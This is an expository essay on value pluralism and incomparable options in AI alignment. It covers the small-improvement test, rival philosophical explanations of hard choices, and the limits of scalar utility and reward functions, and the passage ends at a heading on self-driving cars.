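# Value Pluralism and Incomparable Outcomes in AI Alignment

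## What it means for outcomes to be incomparable

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, that can't all be reduced to one. Pluralism seems to allow for incomparable outcomes, a possibility philosophers have debated for decades. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This might happen when they serve different values in very different ways.

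The possibility that some outcomes are incomparable matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want or ought to want. Much work in alignment assumes that a single score can rank all outcomes and that a system should act to raise that score. But a score can't represent two outcomes as incomparable, because it gives one a higher number or gives both the same number. This may be a harmless simplification or a serious mistake, and we can't tell which until we know exactly what the score leaves out.

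### Preference, utility and reward

An agent, human or artificial, prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. For example, a shopper is indifferent between two identical tins of soup, but would prefer either one if it were a cent cheaper. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

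A utility function gives every option a number. Preferred options get higher numbers, and options the agent is indifferent between get the same number. The numbers may show only the order of preference, like places in a race (an ordinal scale), or also the size of the gaps, like finishing times (a cardinal scale). Either way, an agent whose preferences fit such a function has complete preferences, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Conversely, a theorem shows that complete preferences can be represented by a utility function under some further conditions.

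A reward function also assigns numbers, but it is used to train an AI system. In reinforcement learning, it scores the system's actions or the states it reaches, and the training algorithm changes the system so that it collects more reward over time. The trained system's preferences may differ from the reward function.

Training usually maximises a single number because the algorithm improves a model through many small adjustments and must determine which direction is an improvement each time. An adjustment can raise one score while lowering another, and whether it is an improvement then depends on how much of one score is worth how much of the other. Designers therefore mostly combine the scores into one quantity beforehand.

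Preferences are facts about an agent, while incomparability is a fact about how good the options are, so an agent can lack a preference between options that are comparable. For example, someone may have no preference between two flats merely because she has not visited the second, even if one is better. Below, "hard choice" refers only to a choice between incomparable options, where the difficulty comes from the values at stake and not only from missing facts.

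### Plural values, incommensurable values, incomparable options

Value pluralism holds that there is more than one basic value. Two values are incommensurable if they share no common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces this idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that the side and the diagonal of a square had no common measure in the only numbers they recognised, though they could see that the diagonal was longer. Incomparability is a stronger claim and applies to options. Two options are incomparable if they cannot even be ranked.

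A difference between values is not enough to make two things incomparable. Chang argues for this in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection. Mozart and Michelangelo may seem impossible to rank because music and painting show such different kinds of creativity. Chang therefore invents a third artist, a very bad painter called Talentlessi, whose work has the same kinds of creative merit as Michelangelo's but to a feeble degree. The values being compared are just as different as before, yet Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi.

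A pluralist can even hold that one value always takes precedence over another, so that any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. James Griffin calls this "trumping," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. The two values are distinct, yet every conflict between them has an answer.

Incommensurable values also don't imply incomparable options. Justice and mercy probably share no unit of measurement, but Chang points out that a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's kindness in not writing a ticket. A great gain in one value can clearly outweigh a trivial loss in another. If a hospital can halve its deaths by making its admission form a page longer, nobody needs an exchange rate between lives and convenience to see that the longer form is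 better. Chang remarks in the 1997 essay that one option can be better than another without being better by a measurable amount, such as 2.34 units.

Pluralism may not be necessary for incomparability either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang observes that even a theory with pleasure as its only value could then include pleasures that cannot be ranked against each other. It is debatable whether Mill would still count as believing in a single value. Pluralism does make incomparability easier to believe, since nearly all of the most persuasive examples involve conflicts between different values.

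All of these comparisons are comparisons in some respect. Cheese tastes better than chalk and is probably worse for writing on a blackboard, but it makes no sense to ask which is better without specifying a respect. Chang calls this respect the "covering consideration". In her example, the judge of a piano competition must choose between two finalists on musical talent. If the loser was the more talented musician overall, she can rightly object when the judge defends the decision by the winner's looks, or even by the delightful phrasing of one passage. A claim of incomparability also needs a respect. Two careers may be incomparable in the sense of purpose they would give someone, although one is clearly better for financial security. Not every failed comparison counts as incomparability. The number four and the colour blue cannot be compared in tastiness, but only because neither could have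 a taste, and no real decision depends on that comparison.

*Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post, applies these distinctions to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. The post treats helpfulness and harmfulness as values without a common scale. Even so, if a user asks how to build a bomb, refusing is better for humanity than explaining. The post concludes that developers should ask people which answer is better for humanity overall, rather than score the two values separately and combine the scores. The bomb example is sound, but it is an easy case because one consideration far outweighs the other. The recommendation relies on people being able to answer the overall question for other pairs of answers too, and they may have no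 answer when the options are incomparable.

### How writers use the terms

The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves between authors will find the same word used for different things.

| | "Incommensurable" | "Incomparable" |
|---|---|---|
| Usage adopted here | Of values: they share no common scale of measurement | Of options: neither is better and they are not exactly equal, whatever the explanation |
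| Chang | Of values or options: no cardinal unit measures both | No positive relation of any kind holds between the two |
| Joseph Raz | The same as "incomparable" | It is not true that one is better or that they are of equal value |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Neither is better and they are not equally good | No positive relation of any kind holds between the two |

A positive relation states how two things stand to each other, so "better than" is one but "not better than" is not. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that some options are "on a par", a positive relation distinct from better, worse and equal. She counts these options as comparable, so her use of "incomparable" is narrower than the one here. In this report they are incomparable, and parity is one proposed explanation of why.

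The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) encouraged readers to reserve "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale. But when Andersson and Hsieh revised the entry again in 2025, they used the word for options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Reiff, a legal scholar, also uses it this way.

### The small-improvement test

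When neither of two options seems better, the small-improvement test can check whether they are equal. The test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it is now better than the other. If it is not, the original two were not equal.

*Existentialism Is a Humanism* (Sartre, 1946) describes a case that philosophers often cite. During the war, a student whose elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 came to Sartre for advice. The student badly wanted to avenge his brother. His father leaned towards collaboration and was on bad terms with his mother, who lived only for her remaining son. He could leave for England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help his mother to live. Staying was sure to do some good, but only for one person, while joining would serve a whole nation but might achieve nothing, since he could wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or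 end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre adds that Christian doctrine could not decide for him, because its instructions to love one's neighbour and choose the harder road did not settle which road was harder or to whom he owed the greater love.

Part of the student's trouble was that he didn't know what would happen. To isolate the values, suppose he knew that he would reach England and see combat, and how his mother would take his absence. The choice would still not be easy. Sartre told the story to illustrate how people have to choose without guidance. The test was devised after his lecture, so applying it to the student is an addition to his example. The test goes as follows, with "better" meaning a better answer to the question of what he should do, all things considered.

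1. Joining is not better than staying, and staying is not better than joining.
2. Now improve joining a little: the wait in the Spanish camp will be one week shorter. Joining with the shorter wait is better than joining with the longer one.
3. Joining with the shorter wait is still not better than staying. A week less in a camp does not settle whether to leave his mother.
4. If joining and staying had been equally good, the shorter wait would have tipped the balance, because whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. It did not, so they were not equally good.

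The first step ruled out that either option was better, so none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds, and the options are incomparable. The two tins of soup are different because a one-cent difference is enough to make one the better choice.

The improvement must be small because a large one can make one option better than the other whether or not they were equal to begin with. If joining would have ended the war within days, it might well have been better than staying, but that would not show whether the original options were equal.

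The reasoning appeared in the theory of preference before it appeared in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz later applied it to the goodness of two careers, one as a successful lawyer and the other as a successful clarinettist. In Chang's variant, the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, which seems too little to justify choosing music over law.

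The weak point is the first step, which requires a judgement that neither option is better, not just uncertainty about which one is. Some philosophers think nobody is justified in making that judgement in cases as difficult as the student's, and others explain such cases by vagueness in the word "better". The test shows that treating the pair as a tie does not fit people's judgements, but it does not establish what explains those judgements.

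### A numerical example

The structure is easier to see in a small table that gives each option an invented score on each of two values. The first value could be service to France and the second care for the mother, with A as joining, B as staying and C as some half-measure close to home.

Scalarisation turns several scores into a single number. The most common form multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If w is the weight on the first value, the weight on the second is 1 − w. Assume that no single weight is right, and that any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, meaning that a reasonable person could adopt it without making a mistake. The last three columns show the totals at the lowest, middle and highest permissible values of w.

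| Option | First value | Second value | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 9.5 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.25 | 6.9 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| A- | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One option is better than another if its total is higher at every permissible weight. Two options are equal if their totals agree at every permissible weight. If the order depends on the weight, the options are incomparable.

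A+ is better than A because its total is higher by 0.5w, which is between 0.2 and 0.3 across the permissible range of w. A's total is 3 + 6w and B's is 9 − 6w, so A is ahead when w is above 0.5 and B is ahead when w is below 0.5. This means that neither A nor B is better than the other. They are not equal either, because their totals match only when w is 0.5.

Replacing A with the slightly better A+ moves the crossing point with B from 0.5 to 0.48. This is still inside the range, so A+ and B are unranked. The example therefore meets the small-improvement test, since A+ is better than A but B is unranked against both. Making A slightly worse doesn't produce a ranking either, because A- and B cross at about 0.52, which is also inside the range.

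With the second score held at 3, an option is unranked against B for any first score from 7 to 12. Above 12 it ranks above B at every permissible weight, and below 7 it ranks below B at every permissible weight. If only w = 0.5 were permissible, the option would tie with B at a first score of 9 and be ranked above or below B at any other first score. The incomparability in this example therefore comes from the range of permissible weights, not just from having two values. An option scoring (8.9, 9) would rank above A at every permissible weight, because it gives up only 0.1 on the first value and gains 6 on the second.

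The table also illustrates Pareto optimality, a weaker notion that needs no weights. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A and A- fail this condition when A+ is available, because A+ matches them on the second value and exceeds them on the first. A+, B and C all meet it, even though C ranks below each of the other four options at every permissible weight. C qualifies because the A options score lower than it on the second value and B scores lower on the first. Two Pareto-optimal options may therefore have a clear ranking, as A+ and C do, or none, as with A+ and B.

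## Rival explanations of why some options resist ranking

Philosophers have offered five explanations of why a small improvement fails to settle a choice like the student's. The options may have a ranking that nobody can work out. The word "better" may be too vague to rank them. The options may not be comparable at all, or they may stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Finally, people may be free to weigh the values in several ways without making a mistake.

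Which explanation is correct determines what an artificial agent would need to represent. If a ranking exists but is unknown, designers can keep a single objective and let the agent be uncertain about it. The other explanations make a single objective harder to justify, though perhaps not impossible.

### A hidden ranking

Epistemicism is the view that options seem incomparable only because people don't know how they compare. Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that of any two good things, either one is determinately better or they are determinately equal. An epistemicist therefore rejects the first step of the test and holds that joining is better than staying, worse, or exactly as good, but the student can't tell which.

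Ignorance can produce the same hesitation as a real gap in the ranking. Suppose joining is worth 100 on the true scale, and the student knows only that staying is worth between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely. If a shorter wait raises the value of joining to 101, the chance that joining is better rises from 50% to 52.5%, so he has nearly as much reason for doubt as before.

One of Forrester's two arguments for preferring this explanation is economy. Everyone already accepts that things can be better, worse or equal, and anyone who adds further structure has to explain it. The option of leaving could be improved by tiny steps, from hopeless to ideal. If every pair of options has a ranking, there is one turning point, where leaving goes from worse than staying to better. If there is a real gap in the ranking, there are two turning points, one where leaving stops being worse and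 another where it starts being better, and something has to account for where each falls.

His other argument is that only epistemicists can adequately explain which pairs seem impossible to rank. Ignorance does explain this naturally. If people fail to rank things when the difference in value is too small for them to detect, we'd expect them to find it easy to compare Mozart with a hopeless painter but hard to compare him with Michelangelo.

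Chang replies to this kind of view with a case, retold in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021), that seems to leave no room for ignorance. A diner chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that counts is how good each tastes to her. She has sampled both and is the authority on her own tastes. Yet neither tastes better to her, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet.

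An epistemicist can answer that tasting something doesn't give anyone a precise measure of how much they enjoy it. The diner might enjoy the sorbet slightly more and be unable to detect the difference. This seems a fair answer, but it requires the epistemicist to believe in a fact about the diner's enjoyment that the diner may never be able to discover. Most people who write about hard choices won't accept that, which is weak evidence against epistemicism. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls it a minority position and sets it aside without arguing against it.

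### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that some options resist ranking because "better" has no sharp boundary, not because we are missing a fact. He starts by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end definitely aren't. In between are borderline colours, and no amount of looking will settle whether they are redder.

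Broome analyses vagueness using "sharpenings", which are ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Joining might be better than staying on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others, in which case neither is definitely better. Shortening the wait by a week changes the verdict on only a few sharpenings, so the student still hesitates. But on every sharpening, joining is better than staying, worse or equally good, so one of these three relations definitely holds, even though it isn't definite which.

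The rival possibility is what Broome calls "hard incommensurateness", in which it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equal. He published his original argument against it in 1997.

1. Hold staying fixed, and line up versions of leaving from the most dangerous journey to the easiest.
2. Suppose that in the middle there is a zone of hard incommensurateness.
3. "Better" is vague, so the zone has blurred edges. A version of leaving at the upper edge is definitely not worse than staying, and it is borderline whether it is better.
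4. According to the collapsing principle, if Y is definitely not better than X, but X is not definitely not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y.
5. The version at the edge is therefore definitely better than staying. But it was supposed to be borderline, so there can't be a zone of this kind with blurred edges.

The collapsing principle is attractive because the version at the edge might be better than staying, while staying is definitely not better than that version. Broome thought this advantage should be enough to make the version at the edge better.

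In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson argues that the collapsing principle leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases at all. In one of his counterexamples, he prefers to holiday in any large country over any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better. But if France doesn't count as large, the two are equally good. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the principle rules out borderline cases, but still finds it implausible.

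Broome now accepts Elson's counterexample, but points out that it relies on a contrived preference and isn't a case of hard incommensurateness. He thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. The collapsing argument is therefore weak, because someone would first have to show that the student's case is ordinary.

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without relying on the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Since evaluative words are plainly vague, anyone who wants a further explanation needs to show what vagueness fails to explain.

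Broome's newer argument extends the student's story over two days. On the first day the student can stay or travel by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a riskier route over staying. He could have had the safe route, so something seems to have gone wrong. If the incomparability is hard, Broome can't find a mistake, since the student never chose the worse of his two options. If it is vagueness, one of the two choices must have been wrong, because on every sharpening either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the risky route. Normally there is no answer as to which choice was wrong.

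This result gives the student limited guidance. He stayed on the first day, so he knows that if he leaves on the second, he will have made a wrong choice at some point. Broome denies that this means he ought to stay. If staying on the first day was the mistake, and even the risky route is better than staying now, he should still leave.

Critics may doubt that a problem about a word could matter so much. A paint shop can end an argument about borderline shades by deciding which to shelve under red, but no agreement about how to use "better" would help the student. Wang remarks that tossing a coin often seems unfitting in a choice like the student's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome replies that a zone of vagueness need not be narrow or unimportant, so a great deal can depend on a borderline case. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why stipulation can settle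 the question about paint but wouldn't help the student.

### No relation at all

Joseph Raz accepts the test's results at face value. If one option can only be better than, worse than or equal to another, then the two careers in his example, lawyer and clarinettist, are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz also recognises vagueness in value, but he attributes it to the general indeterminacy of language and treats it as separate from incomparability.

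Raz also argues that some valuable things depend on people refusing to compare them. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. The usual response is indignation. Raz explains that believing companionship and money can't be compared is part of what makes a person capable of that kind of companionship. People who put a price on it may live well, but they can't have that relationship. He doesn't think the indignation arises because companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason.

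Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This objection limits the argument, which shows that some people have good reason not to compare companionship with money, but doesn't show that no comparison exists. The argument also doesn't help much with the two careers, since a person can practise law or music without refusing to compare them.

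If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives, then nobody can justify choosing between incomparable options. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker standard requires only that no available option be better, and the student meets it whichever option he chooses. Chang would still ask how people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. Raz's view permits them to choose that option, but it is less clear how it could support their conclusion.

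### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang's explanation is parity, which she counts as a way of being comparable. The small-improvement test alone can't establish parity, because it is equally consistent with no relation at all between the options. In *The possibility of parity* she therefore adds the chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using Mozart and Michelangelo.

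1. Take a sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative. Mozart and this sculptor are comparable.
2. Line up other sculptors between the bad one and Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last.
3. When two things are very different in kind, a small change along one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into a pair with no relation.
4. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.
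5. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative.
6. So they must stand in some fourth relation.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which several philosophers have questioned. The step resembles a premise in the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain can't turn a heap into a non-heap. The premise seems true of any one grain, but applying it repeatedly implies that a single grain is a heap. A follower of Raz can say that comparability likewise disappears somewhere along the line of sculptors, even if nobody can say where.

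A defender of parity can reply that the cases differ, because it is absurd to call one grain a heap but not absurd to say that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. This answers an objection to the third step without giving a reason to accept it, and a principle that may fail somewhere in a long series can't guarantee what holds at the end. The chaining argument therefore makes parity a serious possibility but doesn't rule out Raz's explanation.

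Philosophers also dispute whether parity is a new relation. Joshua Gert and Erik Carlson both argue that it can be defined using the three familiar ones. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses it in terms of preference, counting two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

### Several permissible orderings

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) builds on that analysis. Comparing two options usually involves several criteria, and often nothing fixes exactly how much weight each criterion should get. A range of weights is then admissible, as in the earlier numerical example, and each set of weights in that range produces a permissible ordering of the options. Two options are incomparable when these orderings disagree about how to rank them.

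Hájek and Rabinowicz add that incomparability comes in degrees. There may be no answer to whether Einstein or Bach was more of a genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and Einstein clearly ranks above Salieri. They measure this by the proportion of permissible orderings that agree, and call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all of these orderings rank it higher.

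In the numerical example, A and B each win on half the range of weights, while the slightly improved A+ beats B on 60% of it. If A's first score is raised from 9 to 11.5, the improved option beats B on about 93% of the range. These percentages assume that the weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the ratio of the two weights is spread evenly instead, A+ beats B on about 69% of the range. The degree therefore depends on how one measures a continuous range of orderings, even when the orderings are the same.

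Broome argues against hard incommensurateness partly on the grounds that leaving should get gradually closer to being better than staying as the journey gets safer. Vagueness explains this gradual change, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings, whereas a zone of hard incommensurateness seems to have no such gradation. But permissible orderings also allow for degrees, so they can explain the change too. Broome himself says that this part of his argument is inconclusive and that gradation could come from another source.

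Treating "almost better" as "better" would be a mistake. Suppose there are a hundred options and a hundred permissible orderings. The first ordering runs from option 1 to option 100, from best to worst, and each of the others starts one option further along and wraps round. Every option then ranks above the next on 99 of the 100 orderings, and option 100 ranks above option 1 on 99 of them as well. An agent that always moved to the almost better option would keep cycling through the same options.

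Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature against an argument of Derek Parfit's. The argument starts with a population of people with excellent lives and moves through ever larger populations with slightly worse lives, each apparently better than the one before. The last is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and the Repugnant Conclusion is that it is better than the first. If some of these populations are only almost better than the one before, the conclusion doesn't follow. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the degrees a step forward but argue that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their objection is to this application, so someone could accept it and still use permissible orderings to explain the student's choice.

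Broome's two-day story is more of a problem. If it is permissible to prefer staying to the safe route, and permissible to prefer the risky route to staying, it is hard to say where the student goes wrong. Hájek and Rabinowicz assume that permissible preferences are transitive, so nobody may hold both of these preferences while also preferring the safe route to the risky one. One defence of the assumption is that to prefer something is to favour it more, and a ranking by "more" can't be circular. Broome answers that on this definition the student can't have held circular preferences at all. He must have changed his mind overnight, and reconsidering and changing one's mind is not generally a mistake. Perhaps the student did nothing wrong, even though changing his mind left him worse off than he might have been.

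The range of permissible weights also needs limits, but it would be odd if a weight of 0.6 were permissible and 0.601 were not. The natural remedy is to make the limits vague, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a model that already contains incomparable options. If that works, vagueness and real incomparability can coexist, which the collapsing argument was meant to rule out.

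### What an artificial agent would need to represent

Each explanation suggests a different internal representation for an agent that has to judge options like joining and staying.

| Explanation | Joining and staying | What the agent would represent | Is there one true ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they tie, but nobody knows which | Probabilities over utility functions | Yes |
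| Vagueness | Neither is definitely better | A set of sharpenings of "better" | No single one, though each sharpening ranks every pair |
| No relation | They don't compare | A partial order, meaning a ranking with gaps | No |
| Parity | They are on a par | A fourth relation | No |
| Several permissible orderings | A preference either way is permissible | A set of weights | No, though each set of weights ranks every pair |

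An agent that is uncertain about the right weights can look much like one that has a set of them, but the uncertain agent can average over the possible weights. Suppose the agent in the numerical example thinks there is one correct weight and that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected total is 6 for both A and B, and 6.25 for A+. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and B, and it prefers A+ to B even though it gives B a 40% chance of being better. Its beliefs reflect the student's hesitation, but its preferences are complete. If instead every weight in the range is permissible, there is no single correct weight to assign probabilities to, so A+ and B stay unranked.

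Sharpenings and permissible weights are mathematically very similar. Both give the agent a set of rankings, and one option counts as better when all the rankings agree that it is. They differ in what the agent could truthfully report. On the vagueness view, it could say that joining is better than, worse than or equal to staying, though not definitely which, while on the permissible-orderings view it should say that none of these relations holds. A bare partial order contains less information than either set, because it records that A and A+ are both unranked against B but not that A+ comes closer to beating B.

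Parity would make a practical difference only if the agent treated options on a par differently from incomparable ones, as Chang thinks it should. In a passage that Wang quotes, she says that some advanced designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but that hard choices are different from all three and need a new approach. In her theory, a person whose options are on a par can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. Wang doubts that this carries over directly to AI systems, which may not respond to reasons.

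### The case for a single objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others take the usual approach, hoping that AI systems can learn a person's reward function and so come to share that person's goals. Goodman thinks hard choices prove this approach wrong, because an objective function can't always represent human decisions. But his argument assumes that Chang is right about parity. If Forrester is right, there is a complete ranking to learn, and a system that can't find it needs better evidence or a way to cope with its uncertainty. The small-improvement test can't show which of them is right, because Chang and Forrester both predict the same hesitation.

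Uncertainty about a single objective can also make an agent quite cautious. An agent that doesn't know what people value has a reason to ask them and to avoid irreversible steps. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about a goal it doesn't know.

A designer who rejects epistemicism could still give an agent a single ranking to act on. For any finite list of options, the designer can always fill the gaps in a partial order without reversing any judgement that one option is better. An agent that follows the completed ranking will never choose an option when a better one is available. If it ranks staying above the safe route, it will also rank staying above the risky one, so it can't repeat the student's two-day detour. On the vagueness view, the agent is using one sharpening of "better". On Hájek and Rabinowicz's view, it can use a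 permissible ordering, which by definition involves no mistake.

This seems a good defence of a single objective for an agent that only has to act, but it is less convincing for one that advises people or acts on their behalf. If the student asked such an agent what to do, it might tell him that staying is better when staying is only one permissible answer. Its single ranking would not distinguish his case from one in which staying really is better. An epistemicist can fix part of this by having the agent report its uncertainty. But the agent would then present the choice as a question with an unknown answer, and the student might put off deciding while he looked for evidence that doesn't exist.

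## What a single score does to outcomes that cannot be ranked

An agent that maximises a single score ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs its designers could not rank. The utility theorem states exactly which preferences such a score can represent.

### The utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state it using four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to an agent's preferences over lotteries. The other two are:

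- **Independence:** mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, it is indifferent between Y and some lottery over X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value (its probability-weighted average) for whichever lottery the agent prefers. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

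The usual method for assigning utilities shows what completeness contributes. It gives a good outcome a utility of 1 and a bad outcome a utility of 0. For an option in between, the agent chooses between that option and a lottery that yields the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. The probability p is raised until the agent is indifferent, and that value of p is the option's utility.

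This procedure fails in the earlier numerical example, where any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first value was permissible. Suppose the good outcome scores 13 on the first value, the bad outcome scores 6, and both score 3 on the second. If the agent judges lotteries by their expected scores, the lottery scores 6 + 7p on the first value. B is unranked against any such option with a first score from 7 to 12, so the agent has no preference between B and the lottery for any p from about 0.14 to 0.86, and it is not indifferent at any p. With a single weight of 0.5, it would be indifferent at a p of about 0.43. Completeness rules out such a range, and continuity then guarantees a break-even point.

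Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. Even when every pair of options can be ranked, a goal can be impossible to express as one number if it violates continuity. A rule that puts safety strictly before everything else violates continuity in this way.

### When a reward can express a goal

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

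In this framework, a goal is a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries on those histories. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, it always produces a lottery over histories that is at least as good. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks policies the same way.

If preferences satisfy the four axioms, some reward function can represent them. The reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. But that change may depend on all the earlier steps, whereas the standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step to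 the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step.

Designers can sometimes work around a failure of the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should turn left in one room and right in another, in either order. The right action in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first, so a reward based only on the latest step can't express the goal. Designers can fix this by including the earlier action in the description of the robot's situation. A failure of completeness has no similar fix, because a reward function that uses more information still gives every history a number.

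In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function can encode only goals for which any two outcomes can be compared. They want researchers to recognise this restriction and be open to other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) emphasises that the result also depends on how one interprets the hypothesis. Comparing policies by what happens from some point onwards is only one natural choice. It leaves two policies unranked if each keeps overtaking the other forever. Conflicting values don't cause this, since any two finite histories are still ranked.

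Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour often violates the axioms, but distinguish that behaviour from the goals people are trying to achieve. Their result assumes that people can express all their goals rationally, and they count completeness as part of rationality. Someone who thinks that the student in Sartre's example had no ranking to express, and was not irrational, will reject that assumption. Because the theorem assumes that goals are complete, it gives no independent reason to think they are.

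### What one weight does

The effect is easiest to see when we compare staying (B) with three versions of joining: A, the slightly worse A-, and the slightly better A+.

| Choice | With a single weight of 0.5 | With every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 permissible |
|---|---|---|
| A- or B | B wins, 6 to 5.75 | Unranked |
| A or B | Tie at 6 | Unranked |
| A+ or B | A+ wins, 6.25 to 6 | Unranked |

With a single weight, a tiny improvement settles a choice, even though people found it just as unsettled afterwards. An agent using this score would send every student in this position to England if the wait in the Spanish camp were a week shorter than in A (A+), and none of them if it were a week longer. A small change in the weight also breaks the tie between A and B. With a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.5, A wins by 6.06 to 5.94, although nobody could say why 0.51 was the right number.

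The margins are misleading too. A+ beats both A and B by 0.25. It beats A at every permissible weight, but whether it beats B depends on the weight the designer chose. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell that choosing between A+ and B is harder than choosing between A+ and A.

This may not matter much for a single student, since neither answer is a mistake if all these weights are permissible. It matters more when one system gives many students the same answer, because a group of reasonable students would probably have split between joining and staying.

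Weighted sums also exclude some Pareto-optimal options, such as C, at every weight from 0 to 1. C scores 5 on each value, so its total is always 5. The totals of A and B always add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more. C falls short of the midpoint between A and B, which scores 6 on each value, so the set of Pareto-optimal options curves inwards there. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that no linear weighting favours options in such a region.

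If an option's value is a weighted sum, C should lose. But the student might care most that neither France nor his mother is badly let down, and so judge each option by the lower of its two scores. C would then win with 5, against 3 for each of the others. This rule also gives each option a single score and ranks every pair, so the failure to select C comes from using a weighted sum, not from using a single score.

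A weight that produces the right behaviour can be hard to find even when one exists. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that on some problems in their work on side effects, tuning an agent to behave safely took much longer with one combined reward than with separate rewards.

### The weights in a self-driving car

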